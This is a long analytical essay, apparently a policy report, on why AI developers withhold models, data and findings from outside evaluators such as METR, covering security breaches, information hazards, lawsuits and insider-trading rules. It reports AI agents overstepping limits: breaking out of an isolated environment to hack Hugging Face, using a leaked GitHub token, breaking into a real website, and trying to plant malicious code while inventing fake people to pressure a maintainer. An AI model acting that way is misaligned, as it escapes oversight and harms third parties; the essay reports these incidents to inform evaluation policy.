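In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. METR watched them try stolen passwords, scan its newly launched services and send deceptive messages to staff. They used AI agents for much of the search for weaknesses.

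At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool that could search one of its databases. The tool was part of a public website where people can read transcripts of AI agents at work, and it was supposed to return only public data, but a bug made unpublished data accessible too. METR had meant the database to hold nothing more sensitive than category 2, but some category 3 material, which is output from sensitive models, had got in by mistake.

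The attackers probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or saw any non-public data. To get such data, they would have had to find the flaw, work out which transcripts were sensitive, and download them without causing an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely.

METR turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A few days later it put the search tool back online, still unaware of the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool down and paid a reward. The attackers never went back to the tool.

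METR is probably right that nobody took the transcripts. However, its records from May were less complete than they would be now, because it later extended its logging of database queries. This slightly weakens the evidence that nothing was taken. METR calls both incidents near-misses. They happened in the period covered by its *Progress Report* (2026), March to June, when it was working with the internal models of four rival developers. An intruder who got past the barriers in those months could have found material from all four in one place.

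METR has since moved its public websites to systems separate from its internal ones, so a mistake on a website should no longer expose private data. It has hired a security lead, closed old systems it didn't need, made its credentials expire sooner, and set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys. It also paid Calif to attack its systems to find more weaknesses.

### Strangers inside Mythos

The most serious known case of 2026 involved a contractor. In April, Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations a preview of Mythos, a model that is very good at hacking, so they could find weaknesses in their own systems. Members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and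 the group used that person's credentials. They worked out where to find the model using details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company.

A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group had used Mythos regularly, but not for hacking, and could also access other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it saw no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, repeats Anthropic's statement that it has revoked the access.

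SiliconANGLE doesn't name the contractor. Many companies that "evaluate" models pay people to rate chatbot answers, so this one may have had little in common with METR. Still, the weakness would apply to any evaluator. A developer can keep a model on approved computers and still lose control of it if a login works from anywhere. Codenames don't protect against a worker who lends out a password, but requiring a physical key to log in would make that much harder.

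This case also shows how little a few evaluators add to the number of people who could leak a model. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Fortune (2026), said thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If "thousands" means at least 2,500, giving access to METR's technical staff of about 25 would increase that number by no more than 1%. Security matters too, and Apple and JPMorgan Chase presumably have far better security departments than a nonprofit does. But a company that has already given an unreleased model to dozens of outside organisations can't easily argue that giving it to one more is unacceptable.

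### OpenAI's review of outside testing

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a review of how outsiders test its models. It was responding to two incidents in which models took unauthorised actions on the real internet, but nobody stole any secrets.

The first incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to pressure the project's maintainer into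 accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

The second happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. A target's invented name happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site.

Neither incident was a theft, but an agent that can open accounts and send files can also leak secrets. At AISI, an agent from another lab left a working access token for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in a public place, and Sol found and used it. Nothing confidential seems to have leaked this way, and AISI says no agent attacked its internal systems. But an evaluator that gives an agent both secrets and open internet access has to guard against leaks by the agent as well as theft by hackers.

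OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky evaluations, how it judges requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolation, credentials and monitoring. It also planned clearer rules for stopping a test and reporting an incident. It said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, and it announced no cuts to evaluators' access. But a stricter procedure for switching off safeguards would affect some of evaluators' most important work.

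The immediate effect was less testing. Irregular paused its evaluations, and AISI stopped the related ones and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. AISI used to allow internet access by default in these tests but now requires a justification for it. It is also adding monitors that can block an agent while it works. As of an October update, AISI had made some security changes but had more to do.

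OpenAI also began to treat security as a condition of deeper access. In September it listed sound security practices among the requirements for effective outside reviews, and its head of external safety reviews said evaluators might have to come to its offices for the most sensitive work, according to 杨's *OpenAI新举措*, a report for a Chinese business news site. The November protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) had called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Less than two years later, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which the evaluator's staff would work at OpenAI.

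### Do developers do any better?

Two weeks before OpenAI announced its review, it reported a worse failure in its own testing, when its agents hacked Hugging Face. No outside evaluator was involved. OpenAI (2026) says the models were working in a "highly isolated environment" whose only route out was a program for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers.

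AISI had left internet access open on purpose and Irregular had left it open by mistake, while OpenAI had tried to block it and its models got out anyway. The comparison isn't quite fair to OpenAI, because it was testing a stronger unreleased model alongside Sol. But OpenAI had more money than either outside tester and knew its own models better, and it still failed to contain them.

Developers have a mixed record of protecting their own secrets too, even when no outside evaluator is involved. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of Google's AI supercomputing centres. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions.

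The case that best supports the developers' fear is also from 2023. Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and poor protection, and point out that Meta hadn't restricted access to the underlying files it sent out. After the leak, anyone could keep a copy that Meta couldn't take back.

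In the known cases, evaluators don't look worse than developers at preventing theft. METR lost credits for public models, whereas the Google employee allegedly took information that a competitor could build with. But only a handful of incidents are known, and both sides have reasons to keep quiet about others. Evaluators also had much less to steal until recently. As they get deeper access, they will attract more capable thieves, including intelligence agencies, which can wait for months and bribe people. METR's attackers apparently wanted money, so their failure to get anything sensitive is weak evidence of how METR would do against a government. Developers' own defences might not stop a government either, but a developer could reasonably want to keep its secrets in one place instead of five.

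### What a thief could do with each item

The security argument is strongest for withholding a model's weights. A thief with a copy can run the model anywhere, train away its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't stop any of this. But evaluators rarely need a copy. Tlaie and Farrell describe a form of access that lets an evaluator run any analysis on a model's internal workings without being able to copy its weights. It is sensible for a developer to refuse to send weights to an evaluator's computers, and the refusal hinders the evaluator little if the developer offers this access instead.

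Keys are less dangerous because the developer can cancel one in seconds, though only after somebody notices the theft. The developer can easily reduce the risk by making keys expire after a few days, restricting them to particular computers, and setting a spending limit. At the average rate of spending in the March theft, a limit of $5,000 a day would have stopped the attacker after about four hours each day, and hitting the limit every morning would have been hard to overlook. METR would have to ask for a higher limit before each large evaluation, which is a small inconvenience.

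Sharing much of the other context that evaluators want creates very little risk of theft. If an employee explains in a meeting how the company responds to incidents, a hacker has no file to copy except the evaluator's notes. A thief would gain almost nothing from a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a test leaked into the training data. A document that the evaluator reads in the developer's office never enters the evaluator's network. The evaluator's notes need some care, and those on the most sensitive subjects should stay in the building too. A developer that cites hackers as its reason for refusing an interview or a yes-or-no answer therefore has a weak case.

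The hardest request to grant is for an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. A stolen access key to such a model would give a hacker or a terrorist a better tool than any on the market, and the attackers who targeted METR in May may have been looking for something like it. Evaluators who study weapons and hacking need this access. A developer has good reason to require them to work in its offices or use a key that expires every evening, and most evaluators could accept either condition.

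## When is the withheld information itself dangerous?

Some of what evaluators ask for would be dangerous to publish because anyone who read it could misuse it. A list of correct answers to questions about making nerve agents is an example. Developers who refuse to release something for this reason often call it an information hazard.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the many types it lists come up often in AI testing. A data hazard is specific material, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out alone, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb. Sometimes the reader only needs to learn that the thing is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many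 publicly known methods is the most harmful, which saves an attacker from having to search.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include lost intellectual property and embarrassment, and Anthropic's worry about speeding up its rivals would count too. So a developer that calls something an information hazard still has to explain how bad the harm would be. Bostrom also thought the best response to many of these hazards is to do nothing, because the benefits of information often far outweigh the harms. He warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

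### Tests about weapons

To find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer needs hard questions and an answer key. The key is dangerous because it consists of correct instructions. The model's best answers are also dangerous once an expert has graded them, because a novice can't easily tell a chatbot's good advice from its mistakes, and the grades would show which is which. Developers are right not to publish any of this.

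But developers leave out much more than dangerous information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found that reports on the safety tests of new models often omit basic facts about how developers ran the tests. Some don't compare the model with people. Some give results only for a model with its safeguards on. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a public benchmark of laboratory questions but changed them from multiple choice to open-ended. That may well make the test better, but readers can't interpret the score unless the report explains the change properly. None of these facts would help anyone make a weapon, so information hazards can't explain why they are missing. One cause McCaslin and colleagues mention is that companies write these reports in a hurry to meet commercial deadlines.

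McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria, which they revised after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, a developer should state, for instance, what threat each test is about, how many questions it has, who or what graded the answers, which safeguards were on, and how well people did on the same questions.

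The standard includes invented examples of good reporting. In one, a developer commits in advance to treating a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would call for more tests. Readers can judge whether that reasoning makes sense without seeing the test questions.

McCaslin and colleagues ask for one sample question and answer per test, but they let the developer black out the dangerous parts. Their own sample hides the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps. A reader can still tell what kind of task it was, that the developer cut about 1,050 words of instructions from the answer, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test.

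Some details should stay out of the public report. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed information on how to acquire such weapons, how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and little-known features of particular pathogens. A developer that omits these details loses no marks if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and the report includes a statement from that party.

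A developer can't use this rule to hide something from everyone. A company that only found a detail embarrassing would still have to show it to an outsider who could tell that it wasn't dangerous. But the company can choose the outsider, and STREAM rates only how well a report describes a test, so a badly designed test can get full marks. Four of the standard's eight authors work at METR or SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and developers might well ask either organisation for such statements.

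*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) mentions that several developers already share many details of their tests with bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

A published score could be an attention hazard, since a would-be terrorist might use it to choose a model. But this is a weak reason for companies to hide scores while they advertise how good their models are at biology.

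### When the evaluator has the secret

Sometimes government evaluators are the ones who must withhold information from the developer. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. An official therefore can't tell AI company staff who lack a security clearance whether a model's answer about bomb design is correct.

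Even a short comment can reveal a secret. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about a weapon, and only one is right. If an official tells the developer that the fourth answer was worrying, the developer learns which one is right. So the official may only be able to say that the model is too dangerous to release, and the developer then has to fix the problem without being told what it is.

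In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, described a partial solution. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it was allowed to share. Anthropic used the list, without needing to know the secrets behind it, to build a filter that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as questions about nuclear medicine. In early tests the filter was right 96% of the time.

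The US government's secret testing now goes well beyond nuclear weapons. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that it isn't entirely clear why the administration keeps this quiet. Some of the NSA's best tools are highly classified, so it has a good reason not to explain how it tests models. That reason doesn't apply to the number of models the government has rejected. Publishing that number would show the public that the testing has consequences while revealing almost nothing to an enemy.

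### Weak points in safeguards

When outside testers find a way around a model's safeguards, they often tell the developer and keep the details private until the developer has fixed the problem. Software companies have long worked this way. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in many companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it.

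AI developers can fairly ask testers for more time before publishing a weakness. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by correcting a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, and blocking one way of asking a question may leave similar ones open. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, so testers may need to warn several developers before publishing. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about such weaknesses with one another.

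None of this is a reason to hide how well the safeguards work. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its experts had needed about 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of a model released six months earlier. This showed the public that safeguards were improving but that experts could still beat them, without giving attackers anything they could use.

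A developer might also want to hide known weaknesses from its next evaluator. Hurel and colleagues warn that someone who gets past a model's safeguards could then use the model as a weapon. However, a good evaluator will probably find many of the weaknesses anyway, and a list would save time and let the evaluator check the fixes. The list is much less dangerous if the fixes work, and if they don't, the developer needs to learn that from an evaluator rather than an attacker.

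### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages private. The NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

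Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

The findings Anthropic kept secret affect algorithms that people rely on now, but it has published other results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos in July. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new method for signing digital documents. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them without putting anyone at risk. On 30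 November it published a third attack, which would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

VandeHei reports that the government had been discussing the problem privately with the companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause it, and VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did.

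Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

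So the companies and governments disclosed the discovery in tiers:

| Who | What they learned |
|---|---|
| Selected staff at Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how to find them |
| The US government | The weaknesses, well before the public |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | Enough to call the finding new and valid |
| The public | That some algorithms in use have weaknesses, that there is no immediate threat, and what to do |

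In Bostrom's terms, the methods are a data hazard, and naming the algorithms would be an attention hazard, because it would tell foreign codebreakers where to look. Even the announcement was an idea hazard, because it revealed that AI can find such weaknesses, but the companies couldn't have warned people without revealing that much. The warning is useful without the details, because the remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The details would still help, for example, a bank with 500 systems to convert and staff to convert 100 a year decide which ones to do first.

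Partial information did some harm too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged, and an official had to tell people they didn't need to hoard food. Bostrom noted that knowing only part of the truth can be dangerous, and that the best response may then be to release more of it. The companies did a little of this on 5 December by saying that the post-quantum standards were unaffected.

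Secrecy also limits who can check the finding. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code, but that subtler results often need human experts. Even a computer-checked proof may not be enough, because someone has to check that it proves the right thing. While the methods stay secret, only experts chosen by the companies or governments can check such results. The British confirmation helps, but it would be stronger if Britain hadn't learned of the discovery from the American government.

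Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that when a discovery threatens systems in use, people need time to assess it and respond. But she points out that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of researchers openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stopped looking, others could find the same weaknesses first, and the defenders wouldn't know. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her article in their statement, want to continue their research. I still think she is right that a pause on research needs a much stronger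 justification than a delay in publishing it.

Her argument also suggests that if others will eventually find the weaknesses, secrecy only delays the danger, and the delay is useful only if people use it to replace the old algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move even their highest-priority systems. If a hostile government found the weaknesses in 2028, the secrecy would have protected the two companies but left many of those organisations exposed.

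### Who already knows?

Information hazards are a good reason to keep answer keys, unfixed weaknesses and attack methods out of public reports, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a specialist who already knows the subject. A virologist who writes test questions for developers won't learn how to grow a virus from reading the model's answers. A government chemical weapons expert probably knows more about nerve agents than anyone at an AI company, and can tell the developer which of the model's answers are right. Other evaluators often don't need this material. METR, for example, can study whether agents escape human control without seeing an answer key on viruses.

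Companies also use trusted specialists when they release models. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would get access to the strongest of those abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Vetting can fail. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before a trial and some scientists doubt the conclusion. But if the FBI was right, he already had the necessary knowledge and access to the bacteria, so an AI model's test results would hardly have helped him.

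Newly found flaws are different because even the best specialists don't know them yet. A leading cryptographer who read the methods behind the December discoveries would learn something new and be unusually able to exploit it, which is a good reason to show the methods to very few people. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Such a rule could keep out most independent evaluators, including those measuring how well a model breaks codes. A less drastic option would be for Anthropic and OpenAI to let three outside cryptographers read the work in a secure room. That would barely increase the number of people who know the methods, and the three could tell the public whether they agree that there is no immediate threat.

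## What legal exposure does disclosure create?

A developer's lawyers may object to sharing a document even if it contains nothing a rival or a terrorist could use. For example, an engineer might email a colleague that the company's chatbot keeps agreeing with users who seem delusional. If the family of one of those users sued, that email could decide the case.

### Do developers give this reason?

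Developers rarely mention lawsuits when they publicly explain why they withhold information. Anthropic's October update on evaluators cites misuse and commercial sensitivity, and OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4. In March 2023 The Verge asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's training data secret because of legal liability. He answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the model's size. The Verge also asked whether OpenAI could say for certain that the data contained no pirated material, and got no reply.

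Companies discuss legal risks with investors. Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, has 90 pages on risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's worry that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". That comes close to saying that discussing danger is legally risky, but it isn't a reason to limit what evaluators see.

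The claim that developers restrict evaluators because they fear lawsuits is mostly an inference by outsiders, though a reasonable one. OpenAI's legal team had to approve METR's summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company that admitted to avoiding scrutiny because of lawsuits would give its opponents something to quote. But developers would say just as little about lawsuits if their lawyers weren't very worried, so their silence doesn't show that legal fear is the reason.

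### What a court can demand

In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. Federal rules allow requests for anything relevant that isn't legally protected, as long as the effort is proportionate to the case. Either side can also subpoena an outsider, such as an evaluator. A non-disclosure agreement doesn't prevent this; at most it requires the evaluator to warn the developer, who can then object in court.

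OpenAI has good reason to think about discovery. Florida sued it in June 2026, eight state attorneys general sued it in October, and it also faces more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states' lawyers will presumably want every test of how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users, including tests run by outside evaluators.

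The states could demand OpenAI's own copies of its test results even if no evaluator had seen them, so giving an evaluator 200 pages of existing results creates little new exposure. Most of the new exposure comes from what the evaluator writes. Its notes and drafts may gather into ten pages what the states would otherwise need months to piece together, and a jury may trust those documents more than an expert the plaintiffs paid.

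Courts sometimes protect researchers' notes. In 1998, Microsoft was defending an antitrust case and sought material from two business professors' interviews with employees of its rival Netscape. The professors had promised the employees confidentiality. A federal appeals court in Boston refused to make them hand over the material, partly because people would be less willing to talk to researchers if courts forced them to break such promises. An evaluator could make the same argument about its interviews with a developer's staff, although a judge might be less protective of an evaluator working under contract with the company on trial.

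A protective order, in which a judge limits who may read the documents, is more dependable. It keeps the documents from rivals and the press but lets the company's opponents in court use them. It also barely reduces the evaluator's independence, since the judge issues it after the evaluator has done the work. A developer could instead allow only spoken briefings and forbid notes, but then the evaluator couldn't go back to check a figure, and nobody else could check the evaluator's work.

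### Legal advice

Attorney-client privilege normally keeps opponents in a lawsuit from obtaining what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence to get legal advice. A client who shows the advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege, and a confidentiality agreement may not preserve it. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California held that a film producer had lost the privilege against everyone else by giving privileged papers to prosecutors, even though the prosecutors had agreed to limit who saw them.

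This matters more with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Anthropic expects them to keep track of the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys its models, and lawyers presumably advise on some of those decisions. A developer can reasonably ask an evaluator to leave the room while lawyers give that advice. The evaluator loses little, because it can assess how dangerous the model is without knowing how the company would defend itself.

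Attorney-client privilege covers legal advice but leaves the underlying facts open to discovery, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). Copying a lawyer into an email doesn't make test results privileged, so privilege is a weak reason for withholding them.

Material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit has a separate protection, which is harder to lose. Dow Chemical showed its auditor, Deloitte, a document about expected tax litigation. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington ruled that Dow had kept the protection, because Deloitte wasn't a likely opponent and had to keep the document confidential. METR isn't a likely opponent of the labs either, so a confidentiality agreement would probably preserve the protection if a lab shared this kind of material with METR.

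A developer's lawyers could also hire the evaluator, hoping that its findings would be protected as part of their legal work. Capital One's lawyers tried this after a hacker stole data on about 100 million people in 2019, hiring the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court in Virginia still ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, because Mandiant already had a contract for such work and would have written much the same report anyway.

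Even if privilege holds, a review directed by lawyers takes away most of the evaluator's independence, because the lawyers choose the questions and the client decides who reads the answers. Publishing the report could forfeit the privilege, so an organisation like METR, whose purpose is to publish evidence, could hardly accept such a review. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement, and a privileged review would be more opaque than the redacted reports she criticises.

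### Written knowledge of a danger

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone is harmed as a result. Plaintiffs usually have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and the easiest way is to find a document in which someone predicted it. In the 1970s a boy was badly burned when another car hit the Ford Pinto he was riding in and its fuel tank caught fire. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, relying partly on Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the tank was vulnerable.

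An evaluator's finding could be used the same way. Imagine that an evaluator tells a developer in May that its chatbot encouraged self-harm in 6% of long conversations with simulated teenagers. The developer releases the chatbot unchanged in June, and a teenager dies in August. A confidentiality agreement wouldn't keep the finding out of court, and a protective order would only limit who outside the case could read it. But if the developer had fixed the problem before release, the finding would be some of its best evidence that it had taken care.

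A developer could avoid this exposure by never finding out, but ignorance carries a legal risk too. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios had missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

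By that reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for refusing outside review even if most of its competitors refused too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their internal models in early 2026, so a developer that refused would also be doing less than its rivals. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the review would have caught the problem. METR's work on losing control of AI agents would probably not have revealed that a chatbot encourages delusions, so even if OpenAI had refused METR, that wouldn't help the states much in their case against it.

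Some plaintiffs can sue without secret documents. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing their most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' public warnings, according to Claims Journal (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI, a small news site, points out that statements in a prospectus carry legal liability, unlike the company's earlier public warnings. Warning investors about a danger gives a company a defence if the danger materialises and they sue, but it also helps other people who are injured show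 that the company foresaw the harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic still downplayed the danger "quite a lot". Anthropic evidently decided that admitting the risk in general terms was legally acceptable. A specific finding, such as an evaluator's report that the company's monitors missed 30 of 100 sabotage attempts, would be far more useful to a plaintiff.

Legislators could remove much of this exposure without making evaluators less independent. In federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. Many courts don't extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair, so an outside inquiry into an incident like the Hugging Face hack could still be used against the developer. But Congress has barred people who sue for damages over an air crash from using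 the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report as evidence, although they can still prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for evaluators' reports would make it easier for companies to invite evaluators in, but it would also make lawsuits harder for victims, who have fewer resources than the companies.

### Pirated books and private conversations

A developer can owe billions of dollars in a copyright case because of where it got its training data. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books, but that this didn't excuse downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and the court gave its final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).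 If a jury had found the copying deliberate, it could have awarded up to $150,000 a book, or about $72 billion in total.

Authors and news publishers are still suing OpenAI and Microsoft, so those companies' lawyers have reason not to want outsiders looking through file names. Evaluators' findings could also contradict a company's public statements. Stanford CRFM quotes Anthropic as saying that its web crawler follows industry practice on "robots.txt", the file website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Publishers would like to know whether that is true, and someone with access to the crawled pages could check.

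A confidentiality agreement wouldn't stop a court from questioning the evaluator about what the developer disclosed. As with trade secrets, the developer is better protected if it discloses what share of the training text covers each topic instead of where the text came from, because safety questions seldom depend on whether a text came from a journal's website or a pirate library.

When an evaluator does need to read the training data, developers could follow the example of the copyright cases. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers and experts for the authors suing it inspect training data under conditions much like those courts set for source code. It would be odd for OpenAI to refuse similar terms to an evaluator who isn't suing it.

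Sharing transcripts raises privacy problems. Evaluators mostly generate their own transcripts, but to investigate an incident they may need conversations with real users, who tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A user who agreed to let a company train on a conversation didn't necessarily agree to let an outside evaluator read it. The EU's data protection law requires a legal basis for such sharing and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A developer can bring the evaluator in as a "processor", which handles personal data only on the developer's instructions. This addresses the legal problem but makes the evaluator less independent, since it can't follow up a surprising result without the developer's approval.

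It is usually better to remove names and other identifying details from transcripts before sharing them. In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with such details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Both judges relied on the removal of those details and on a protective order. Giving an evaluator a few hundred transcripts would be a much smaller intrusion, though it is hard to remove every identifying clue from a long conversation.

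### Evaluators and the share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so an evaluator may now know things that would move their price. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls failures by AI agents "a real investment risk" and advises investors to look for disclosures about serious safety incidents and testing. Evaluators often learn about such incidents and test results before the public does. The problem isn't entirely new, since Google and Meta were already listed when METR examined their internal models. But those two make most of their money from advertising, while Anthropic depends on its models.

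US law forbids people to trade on material non-public information in breach of a duty. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The duty can apply to people who don't work for the company. In 1997 the Supreme Court endorsed the prosecution of a lawyer who had made over $4 million by trading on a secret takeover plan of his firm's client. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, anyone who agrees to keep information confidential takes on this duty too. An evaluator who has agreed to confidentiality and learns that Anthropic will postpone a model after a failed safety test therefore can't sell its shares or tip off a friend to sell them.

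A non-disclosure agreement helps the company because it brings the evaluator within the insider-trading rules. The agreement should also include a sentence explicitly promising not to trade, to avoid a dispute over whether a promise of secrecy is enough. In 2009 a judge in Texas dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban on the ground that promising to keep a secret isn't the same as promising not to use it, though an appeals court later revived the case.

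Promising not to trade on the information would be almost no burden for evaluators. Anthropic already says they shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate, and METR's confidentiality rules limit how many people could trade. A large firm such as Accenture would have to keep a list of everyone with access, as banks and law firms do.

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, is meant to stop companies from telling favoured investors important news before everyone else. A listed company that gives material non-public information to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must publish the information at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was unintentional. The rule doesn't apply to disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. It also mostly doesn't cover disclosures to nonprofit evaluators,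 or to the members of Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee unless they were shareholders likely to trade. Regulation FD is therefore not a valid reason to refuse an evaluator who will sign a confidentiality agreement.

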